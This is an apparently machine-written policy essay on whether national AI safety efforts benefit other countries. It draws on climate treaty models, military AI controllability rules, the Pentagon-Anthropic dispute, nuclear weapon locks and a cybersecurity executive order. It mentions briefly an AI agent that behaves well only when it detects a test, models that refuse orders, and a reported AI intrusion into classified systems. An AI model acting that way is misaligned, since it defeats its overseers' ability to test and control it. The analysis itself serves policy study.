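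AI safety has similar shortcuts. A company can add a filter that stops a model from giving customers dangerous answers, but the filter does nothing if a thief copies the model and runs it without the filter. A government that only wants a trustworthy product at home may be content with the filter.

The global benefit of cutting carbon is also easier to measure than that of AI safety. Each kind of fuel releases a known amount of carbon dioxide, so leaving a ton of coal in the ground helps the climate by the same amount whatever the motive. No such ratio connects testing a military drone with the risk of an engineered pandemic. Even an exact figure for the national benefit of AI safety would therefore leave its jointness unknown.

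### Whether national benefits bring countries into treaties

Finus and Rübbelke asked whether national benefits draw more countries into a climate treaty and make it more successful. They found little sign of either, mainly because a country keeps its national benefit whether or not it signs. In the models behind the earlier examples, national benefits left the number of signatories at three or reduced it from five to three. Their remaining model assumes that each further cut in emissions brings less benefit than the last, both at home and abroad. In that model, no stable agreement has more than two members. A national benefit can hold together a pair that would otherwise split up, but this hardly ever happens with ten or more countries.

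Finus and Rübbelke measured an agreement's success by dividing the gain it brings by the gain that full cooperation would bring. When ten identical countries each choose how much effort to make, an agreement among three of them achieves about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation, with or without national benefits.

The result can be worse when each country must either act or do nothing. In the earlier ten-country example, five countries act when there is no national benefit, and the total net gain is 5 out of a possible 10. When there is a national benefit, only three act, and the total is 4.2 out of a possible 14.

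Brumme and Rübbelke are more hopeful because they assume that climate policy achieves nothing unless enough countries take part. Suppose cutting emissions costs each of two countries 6, and each gains 10 if both do it. A country that cuts alone loses 6, so it will cut only if it thinks the other is at least 60 percent likely to do the same. Two countries that both want to cooperate may therefore do nothing. A national benefit of 3 is too small to justify acting alone, but it makes cooperation easier to start by reducing the possible loss to 3 and the required confidence to 30 percent.

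The outlook is less clear when a country can also profit by raising its emissions. In Brumme and Rübbelke's model, if both this profit and the national benefit of cutting emissions are large enough, one country may cut its emissions while the other pollutes more, and neither has reason to change. This outcome would not be stable without the national benefit.

They also suggest creating a benefit that only participants receive, such as the results of a joint research programme. Suppose three countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 5, for a national benefit of 1. If at least two cut, all three also gain 1 for each country that cuts. Two countries cutting together would each lose 2, so nobody acts. Shared research worth 2.5 to each member would make cutting worthwhile for two countries, and research worth 4 would bring in the third. A country that leaves would lose this benefit, unlike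 cleaner air, so members have a reason to stay.

Climate treaties have often set a minimum number of members, with mixed results. The Paris Agreement needed 55 countries that together produced at least 55 percent of global emissions, and it came into force in November 2016, the year after its adoption. The second phase of the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, needed 144 countries and came into force on 31 December 2020, a few hours before it was due to end.

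Brumme and Rübbelke assume that gaining national benefits never reduces global ones. They acknowledge that this may be unrealistic, since countries that receive climate funding may prefer projects that help themselves and do little for the climate. A government could likewise sign an AI safety agreement and meet its terms with work that mostly protects its own networks.

Whether NATO or carbon pricing is the better precedent for AI depends on the danger. An agreement to prevent loss of control might work only if both the United States and China joined. Each would find it less risky to begin if the safety work also brought benefits at home. But either could race ahead while the other took care, much as one country can pollute more while its neighbour cuts back.

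Defence against criminals who misuse AI is closer to Finus and Rübbelke's models, because each country's effort helps a little and a country outside the agreement keeps the protection it has built for itself. Access to members' test results and incident reports could give such a country a reason to join, but warnings that only members can read protect fewer people.

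## The US military: AI that is reliable and answers to commanders

Armed forces wanted predictable weapons long before they contained AI. An unpredictable weapon can kill the soldiers it is meant to protect, so a country clearly benefits from making its weapons more predictable, whatever other countries do about safety.

### What an unpredictable weapon costs its own side

On 23 March 2003, a few days into the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. A British military inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery also had no direct link to the wider air defence network, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United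 States. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

Days later, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar after cockpit instruments warned that a missile system was tracking the plane. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the Patriot ran largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the system's software. The board recommended giving operators more control.

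Besides causing friendly fire, a drone's mistake could start a fight between two countries that neither government ordered. If a drone mistakes a foreign patrol boat for an attacker and sinks it, the other government has no quick way to tell that this was an accident and may shoot back.

Commanders may also refuse to use a system they don't trust, or restrict it so tightly that it is hardly worth having. The Pentagon made this argument in a 2022 strategy for "Responsible AI", its name for its work on safe and trustworthy AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, the Pentagon reasoned that trust would overcome hesitancy and so speed up adoption.

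Modern AI makes the problem harder. Engineers wrote the Patriot's rules for classifying targets, so they could find the faulty rule afterwards and change it. Nobody writes the rules a large language model follows, so testers have to infer its future behavior from its past behavior.

### The memorandum of June 2026

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and applies to military and intelligence agencies, while Executive Order 14409 covers the defence of civilian networks. The White House wants every AI system these agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

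A system can have some of these qualities without the others, as the Patriot did. It was reliable in the White House's sense because it could hit incoming missiles under the conditions its designers expected. But it couldn't cope with a friendly plane whose identification signal had failed, so it was not robust. It was controllable in principle, since the soldiers could hold their fire, but with one minute to decide and poor information, they had little chance to use that control.

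Steerability matters more for AI models than for older weapons because developers can train a language model to refuse some requests, or to give one person's instructions priority over another's. The White House's definition of steerability refers to "a given set of objectives" but leaves open who chooses them. The Pentagon was already in court over that question with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

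Most of the memorandum's orders came with deadlines.

| Order | Who must carry it out | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Update the directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War | 3 September 2026, with a review every year |
| Plan computing facilities, including a test range for AI | White House science and budget officials, with other agencies | 3 September 2026 |
| Write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Intelligence, defence and National Security Agency chiefs | 3 October 2026 |
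| Submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | Secretary of War, through the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October 2026 |
| Prioritise research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability | All the agencies concerned | No date |

The research order is the most likely to benefit people outside the military, but it has no deadline or budget. Agencies must "prioritize" the research for the sake of their missions, including constitutional protections, but the whole memorandum depends on Congress funding it.

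The testing orders require agencies to test systems for security as well as function, and the standard methods must cover how to keep checking high-security systems once they are in use. The White House also defined "AI incident response" to include accidental malfunctions as well as attacks, so agencies must deal with systems that fail on their own.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Waivers can be granted for up to a year, for instance when an operation depends on the supplier.

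There is a sound safety argument for this. If a supplier can switch off a military system remotely, a hacker who breaks into the supplier may be able to do so too, and the supplier itself might go bankrupt or object to a particular war. But the same access lets the supplier repair faults it discovers after the sale, and waiting for official approval could delay an urgent repair. A supplier that could shut down a model acting outside its users' control might also be a useful last defence, but the memorandum leaves that defence to the government.

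The rest of the memorandum is largely about speed. Agencies must make the most advanced frontier models widely available to national security staff "without delay", and buy from several suppliers so that they don't depend on one. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The White House complained that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy".

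The limits on use come from the law and the chain of command. The memorandum forbids unlawful or unauthorised surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting civil liberties. The privacy organisation EPIC describes the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

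### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's rules for weapons that choose their own targets are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. The directive was meant to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", such as the one that killed the Tornado's crew. It listed possible causes of these failures, including human error, poor interaction between people and machines, lost communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks.

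The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban any particular weapon. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended must break off or request further instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins, and again before troops receive them.

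The Pentagon last revised these rules in January 2023, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The revision took account of advances in AI, created a senior oversight group and clarified each office's responsibilities. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it, said it was "not a major policy change".

Trump's memorandum called for another update within 90 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put that deadline in early September. By early December, there appeared to be no public report of a new version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished an update without publishing it.

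In its instructions for the update, the White House required the new rules to ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and that the systems it adopts "respect the chain of command". The 2012 directive was mainly about weapons firing by mistake. In the new wording, the White House also addresses obedience and assumes that the military will adopt these systems.

The Pentagon must now review the rules every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this is the first fixed schedule for revising them. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with AI, but they also give each administration regular opportunities to loosen the rules.

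The definition of an autonomous weapon may change too. CSIS discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. A narrow definition could miss systems like the Patriot in 2003. If software picks the target and a soldier has a minute to approve it, the weapon cannot fire without human intervention, but the soldier may have little real say in the decision.

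Congress may set its own limits. A Senate panel has approved rules on military AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### Money and staff for checking military AI

The Pentagon does not appear to publish a single budget for AI assurance, and the available figures cover broader programmes. In 2018 its research agency, DARPA, announced a campaign of more than $2 billion for AI research. The campaign's aims included making AI more robust and better able to explain its decisions, but most of the money could have gone to making AI more capable.

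One DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, dealt directly with assurance. Announced in 2019, it funded defences against inputs designed to fool AI, such as a sticker that makes a vision system misread a road sign. In 2021 DARPA and its partners, including IBM and Google researchers, released a test platform, a software toolbox and a dataset to the public. Any hospital or carmaker in the world could use them, so this military safety work had high jointness.

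GAO reports that the Pentagon had 378 uses of AI in February 2026, ranging from target recognition to AI agents. The division that promotes Responsible AI had permission in 2023 to hire ten people. It had filled three of those posts by February 2026, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Individual services have their own staff to check AI, but three people in the central division can't give each project much help.

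GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, which are too few to represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and four said their projects' requirements did not match the department's Responsible AI principles. The White House's definition of controllability includes the ability to monitor a system, but three officials did not know whether anyone would continue to monitor theirs after deployment.

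The Pentagon has also changed what it means by Responsible AI. In 2020 it adopted ethical principles for AI, and by 2022 it had turned them into 64 strands of work. GAO found that a new strategy in January 2026 redefined the term as using models free from company restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. That month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

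Demand for such systems is growing. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command at the end of September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that guidance issued two months later set deadlines for establishing it. GAO recommended clearer responsibilities and more staff for Responsible AI. The Pentagon agreed, but a GAO representative told NPR that the department had not made the changes by 22 October.

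### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

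In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new terms, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Over the next few days, Trump and Hegseth responded by ordering all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that they also barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts if its products might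 expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. By that account, the dispute was over who should decide how the military uses AI. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating its military policy.

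Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a different reason for each prohibition. The company said AI was not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, and it opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Better technology could remove only the first objection.

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, which Anthropic (2026) distinguished in a brief to the appeals court. The company challenged the use of each law in a separate court, and the results conflicted.

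| | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Federal district court in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | A separate defence procurement law |
| Early ruling | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation | 26 March: suspended the designation |
| Main ruling | 25 September: upheld the designation, 2–1 | 27 August: struck the designation down |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's views? | No | Yes |

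In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She blocked the government-wide ban and the order against contractors, and said the government had submitted "slim" evidence to justify its actions.

Thayer (2026) objected to the ruling on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer argued that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of a vital system.

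The judges in Washington were more receptive to that argument. In April they refused to suspend the designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they weighed a limited financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict". In September the majority, over Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent, said it was reasonable to designate Anthropic after the company refused to change its terms. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

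If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but the government can't ban it everywhere else. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings by its panels since 2018.

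### Controllable by whom?

The dispute is a useful test of what the American government wants from AI safety, because the government had to choose between a model it was already using and freedom from the supplier's limits, and it gave up the model. It may not have lost much, since it could buy from other companies, but the choice suggests that the Pentagon puts a high value on having the final say.

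Both sides could appeal to safety. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a court hearing, Katsas said there was still a concern that the model was "unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". The judges suggested that this unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the supplier, could justify treating Claude as a risk. But a model's unpredictability would also be a reason not to let it choose whom to kill.

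A model may refuse an order because it is malfunctioning or because its developer intended it to. The difference hardly matters to a commander in the middle of an operation, because either way the system has failed when it was needed. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to want to know in advance what a model will refuse. It could learn this through testing and still accept some limits, as it does with weapons that have safety catches. Instead, it demanded that suppliers give up any right to restrict lawful uses.

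An AI system that obeys its commanders perfectly is safer in one respect, since it won't act against their wishes, but it does nothing to prevent harm that they order. Anthropic's prohibitions were a small outside check on such harm, although a private company is not accountable to voters and could also use its power badly. Without that check, the limits are the law, the courts and the officers' own judgement, and people in other countries have little say over any of these.

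### Does the research make other countries safer?

The optimistic view is that the military is funding safety research that the whole world needs. People worried about losing control of advanced AI want much the same controllability as the White House does. The military also plans to use frontier models, so its research could extend beyond drones. Generals and safety researchers would both object to an AI agent that behaves well only when it detects a test.

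The benefits can spread in several ways. Since the White House wants agencies to adapt commercial AI, a company that makes its model easier to correct for a military customer may include the improvement in what it sells to other customers. The memorandum also calls for partnerships to protect leading AI companies from theft, which would help keep dangerous models away from criminals as well as from China. If American weapons make fewer mistakes, foreign soldiers and civilians are less likely to die by accident.

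But much of the work may stay secret. The White House ordered a classified annex to the memorandum and called for testing methods "at appropriate classification levels". It planned for American agencies to exchange data and models, but announced no comparable plan to share safety research with other countries. NPR notes that the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines had encouraged cooperation with allies on global norms, but Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, pointed out that they were only a memo. Secret research can't help a Chinese or Indian laboratory control its own models, though it can still prevent accidents with American weapons.

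Military demand could also draw scarce experts away from work on global risks. When that happened in the earlier ten-country example, a national benefit helped the rest of the world only if jointness was above about 0.19. Open tools for testing AI would probably exceed that threshold, but fitting a targeting system to one type of aircraft probably would not.

The pessimistic view is that assurance speeds up an arms race, because commanders who trust AI will use more of it and their rivals will want to catch up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army runs 1,000 missions a year with an AI weapon and has ten serious accidents. Better testing cuts the accident rate by four-fifths, which leads the army to run 10,000 missions a year. Each mission is much safer, but the army now has 20 accidents a year. Testing lowers the total only if use grows less than fivefold. If a rival responds by rushing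 to deploy a less tested weapon, its accidents add to the total.

The Pentagon's documents support part of this argument. Its 2022 strategy described trust as a way to speed up adoption, and GAO says officials gave the Responsible AI division the same purpose. This doesn't prove that assurance causes an arms race. Hegseth was pressing for faster adoption while most of the division's posts were vacant, so the Pentagon might well have deployed just as many systems with less testing. In that case, more testing would have reduced accidents without increasing deployment.

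The effect on rivals therefore depends on whether commanders must wait for the tests. If a failed test can delay a weapon, assurance makes the military slower as well as safer, and a rival has less reason to rush. Directive 3000.09 has allowed for such delays since 2012 by requiring reviews before development and deployment, so its next version will matter to other countries too. The standard testing methods due in October could help those countries more directly, but the White House asked for the methods to be published only "where appropriate".

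## Nuclear weapon locks and Soviet warheads: safety given to a rival

In the early 1960s the American government worried that its nuclear weapons might not stay under its command, so it adopted a coded lock. American officials then told the Soviet Union about the lock. Thirty years later, the United States began spending billions of dollars to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons.

### A lock on the bomb

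A permissive action link, or PAL, keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design American nuclear weapons, developed the device in 1960.

By then the United States had stationed nuclear weapons across Western Europe, some of them for allied forces to use against a Soviet invasion. Only the president could legally authorise their use, but little physically prevented anyone else from using them. Burr (2014) recounts that in late 1960 Harold Agnew, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited an airbase where German fighter-bombers carried American bombs. Agnew asked the young American guarding them what he would do if the German pilots tried to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew advised him to shoot the bombs.

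President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit locks, according to the National Security Archive. In June 1962 he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out four possible purposes in a memo attached to the order, The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962):

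- stopping a "psychotic" individual from setting off a weapon
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or battle
- making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force.

Wiesner expected the locks to serve the first purpose well and to deter unauthorised use by troops. The last purpose would need more research, probably into weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock.

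Longer-range missiles and most aircraft bombs would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number to open. Some bombs could not go off without an arming plug, and these would get a combination lock over the plug's socket. Troops with short-range missiles and artillery shells would keep the plugs in self-destructing safes. The programme would cost about $23 million.

The locks brought the United States a national private benefit, because all four purposes served it and no other country's locks could keep a German pilot from using an American bomb. They also had high jointness, because an unauthorised attack would probably have hit the Soviet bloc and could have started a war that devastated Europe.

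Even so, the American military strongly opposed them. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, explains that officers resented the idea that they couldn't be trusted and feared that the locks would make weapons less reliable. American weapons were supposed to work whenever ordered and never otherwise, but the forces often cared more about the first requirement. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told Burr that Minuteman missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union from American soil, had no locking codes until 1977.

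The navy made a similar choice in the 1980s when it rejected a less accident-prone explosive for a submarine missile's warhead because the extra weight would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry. A military service can reject a safety measure that would benefit the whole country if the service has to give up firepower for it.

### What the Soviet Union learned

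American locks on nuclear weapons could not stop a Soviet officer from launching a Soviet missile. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American safeguards in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. Bellovin reports that the United States offered its lock technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. The Soviets declined, preferring to have the military, the KGB and a political officer watch one another.

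In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971), which states that a malfunction, a human error or an unauthorised act could trigger a nuclear disaster despite elaborate precautions. It required each government to maintain and improve its own safeguards and to notify the other of dangerous accidents, but not to hand over any technology.

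It is hard to tell how much the American disclosures changed Soviet practice. The Soviet Union eventually fitted similar devices, but Podvig (2025) writes that they came "much later" than its early deployments. Protection was still uneven three decades after the disclosures. In September 1991 Gennady Pavlov, who had 30 years' experience with Soviet nuclear systems, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the country's 15,000 smaller battlefield weapons had fewer locks than its long-range ones. Still, the United States gave up so little through the disclosures that even a small chance of success could justify them.

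France received more help in the 1970s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prevented the United States from passing on weapons technology directly, so American scientists used "negative guidance". French scientists described their work on locks, and the Americans told them when an approach was wrong, without giving them an American design.

### Paying to secure Soviet weapons

In August 1991 hardline officials tried to seize power in Moscow. About three years earlier, the physicist Roald Sagdeyev had proposed that Soviet and American experts work together on command and control, but the Soviet general Mikhail Moiseyev turned him down. During the coup, Sagdeyev told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that Soviet computers came "from the Stone Age" and urged the United States to send better ones.

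The coup failed, but the Soviet Union was falling apart. In November Congress passed a proposal by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to spend up to $400 million from the defence budget on helping to transport, store and destroy Soviet weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, the senators warned that thieves might take warheads or officials might sell them, and that weapons could spread around the world. They presented the money as protection for Americans, and William Perry, a later defence secretary, called the programme "defense by other means".

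The purpose changed as the immediate danger passed. By the mid-1990s, experts were warning Congress that terrorists could obtain material from Russian nuclear and chemical facilities, where security was deteriorating. Congress responded by paying for better protection at nuclear sites. In January 2001, an Energy Department task force called the possible theft and sale of Russian weapons or materials America's "most urgent unmet national security threat".

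Spending on this and related programmes reached about $1.65 billion in the 2013 fiscal year, but some of that money by then went to countries outside the former Soviet Union. The administration had requested around $880 million for the former Soviet states that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

The programme deactivated more than 7,500 nuclear warheads, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*. With the programme's funding, Kazakhstan gave up its inherited nuclear weapons in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus in November 1996. American money was only part of the reason. Arms treaties already required Russia to scrap many missiles, and Ukraine could not readily have used the weapons on its soil because they depended on Russian-controlled locks and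 command systems. But Russia's economy was very weak, and the work would probably have gone more slowly without the money.

Most of what the United States gained was its share of a global benefit. Americans would have been just as safe from a stolen Soviet warhead if Germany or Japan had paid to guard it, so the United States had a reason to free ride. It paid anyway because it had so much to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that guarding a group of warhead stores costs $400 million and is worth $1 billion to the United States and $3 billion to everyone else. The United States gains even if it pays the whole cost.

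Congress was slower to help countries that seemed less urgent. In the debate over the 2003 defence budget, the Senate voted to let the Pentagon spend up to $50 million of the programme's money outside the former Soviet Union. The House objected, and negotiators removed the provision. Congress later approved such spending, and in 2004 Albania asked for help destroying its chemical weapons. The programme now works with more than 30 countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

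### Why some rivals got help and others didn't

An accident with any country's nuclear weapons could be disastrous for the United States, yet the United States has helped some nuclear powers with safety much more than others. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined why in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study of when states transfer nuclear safety and security technology.

Ding's explanation starts with how complex the technology is. If a safety method is simple, its inventor can share the general idea and leave the other country to work out the rest. A complex method also requires tacit knowledge, which engineers gain through experience and can't easily write down, so experts from both countries have to work together closely and may give away secrets about their own weapons. This cooperation is more likely to succeed if they already trust one another.

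| Country | What was at issue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | The idea of coded locks | American officials shared general information |
| Russia, from the 1990s | Security for warheads and nuclear material | The two countries worked together for years |
| China, 1990s | Lock technology, at China's request | The United States refused |
| Pakistan, from about 2000 | Locks and other protection for its arsenal | The United States withheld the locks but gave other help |

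Bellovin's account of weapon design shows why locks are hard to share in detail. A good lock has to block something the weapon can't explode without, or a thief could bypass it. An engineer who explained exactly where to fit the lock would therefore reveal how the weapon fires. But the code is kept outside the weapon, so the United States could describe the principle without making its own bombs easier to use.

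The Clinton administration turned China down because it believed sharing lock technology would reveal too much about American weapon design. Contact between the two countries' civilian scientists had not created enough trust for work on warheads. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes cooperation on nuclear science, power and civil safety that began soon after the political opening of the early 1970s. American and Chinese weapons laboratories also began working together on nuclear security in the 1990s, but stopped after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

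The United States and Pakistan distrusted each other. American officials decided they could not legally share the locks with Pakistan, and Pakistani officials feared an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch". The United States instead spent about $100 million on help that included helicopters, night-vision equipment and training for guards. Pakistan reportedly developed its own version of the locks.

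Four cases are too few to separate the effect of trust between experts from the other differences between the cases. In the 1990s Russia was poor, relatively friendly to the United States and in obvious need of help, while American suspicion of China was growing. Despite years of cooperation between experts, much of the work in Russia wound down after the Pentagon's agreement with the country expired in June 2013. China and the United States opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026) reports that their rivalry has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still met there in July 2026. Trust between experts can make a transfer possible once governments want it, but it does not seem to be a substitute for their consent.

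### When self-interest reached across the border

The United States' strongest reason to help was the danger to itself. A stolen Soviet warhead could have ended up in an American city, and an unauthorised Soviet launch could have begun a war between the two countries. Woolf (2001), in *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*, puts reducing the threat to the United States first among the programme's aims. A government has less reason to pay when an accident would harm only its rival's citizens.

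The help also had to avoid strengthening the rival. General information about locks did not strengthen it, and destroying Soviet missiles reduced the force facing the United States. American officials judged that giving China a detailed lock design would strengthen China. The effect of money is harder to judge, because every dollar the United States spent guarding Russian warheads could have freed a Russian dollar for new weapons. That risk was smaller in the early 1990s, when Russia might otherwise have left the warheads poorly guarded.

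Finally, the rival had to accept the help. Moiseyev rejected joint work on command and control in the late 1980s, but a few years later the collapse of the Soviet state made American assistance much harder to refuse. Russia had to let foreigners near some of its most secret sites, and the United States had to trust that its money was going where Russia said. Experts who had worked together could judge these risks better than diplomats meeting for the first time.

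RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the history of permissive action links (PALs) to argue that the United States may want to make its competitors safer out of self-interest. It warns that technical help could also improve China's AI capabilities, and suggests that risk management protocols and incident reporting may be safer subjects for cooperation.

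### Do safer weapons lead to more weapons?

Locks reduce the chance that any one weapon will go off without permission, but they can also make governments willing to keep more weapons or move them closer to the enemy. This happened to some extent in Europe. Kennedy had stopped supplying weapons to allies because he doubted the United States could control them, and the plan for locks removed that obstacle. Bellovin says the generals came to accept PALs because the locks let them place battlefield weapons near the front line with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

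A rival might respond in the same way. A government that doesn't trust its missile crews may store warheads separately from the missiles, which makes a sudden launch difficult. With reliable locks, it could mount the warheads and keep the missiles ready to fire. Accidents would become less likely, but leaders could launch a deliberate attack faster, perhaps in response to a false alarm. If the danger of a deliberate launch rose by more than the danger of an accident fell, giving the rival locks would have negative jointness.

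However, the locks did not necessarily make deliberate use easier. Wiesner pointed out that commanders could hold the code at any level. If a senior headquarters kept it, troops at the front could not fire without a message from above, which could slow down a nuclear attack. If the local American officer had it, the weapon would be as ready to fire as before.

Nunn–Lugar is less open to this objection because it paid for destroying weapons as well as guarding them. When relations worsen, as they did between Russia and the United States, a government can put a locked warhead back into service, but it can replace a dismantled missile only if it has enough money to build another.

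## Executive Order 14409: protecting US networks and infrastructure

Hospitals, banks and governments worldwide run much of the same software. A country that finds and repairs flaws in its own networks can therefore protect others with little extra effort if it shares the repairs. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after AI models had become very good at finding such flaws.

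### The model behind the order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find weaknesses in important software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic withheld it from the public and offered early access to selected security researchers and organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences first. Defense One (2026) reports that the programme later grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

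Mythos alarmed officials in Washington. In early May the New York Times reported that the administration was considering mandatory pre-release reviews of new models, and SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* names Mythos as the catalyst. A day later, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024, when CAISI was called the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (Insurance Journal, 2026).

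Trump rejected one draft of the order in May. That draft would have given the government 90 days of access to each new model, and the final version reduced this to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

On 11 June, nine days after the order, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command.

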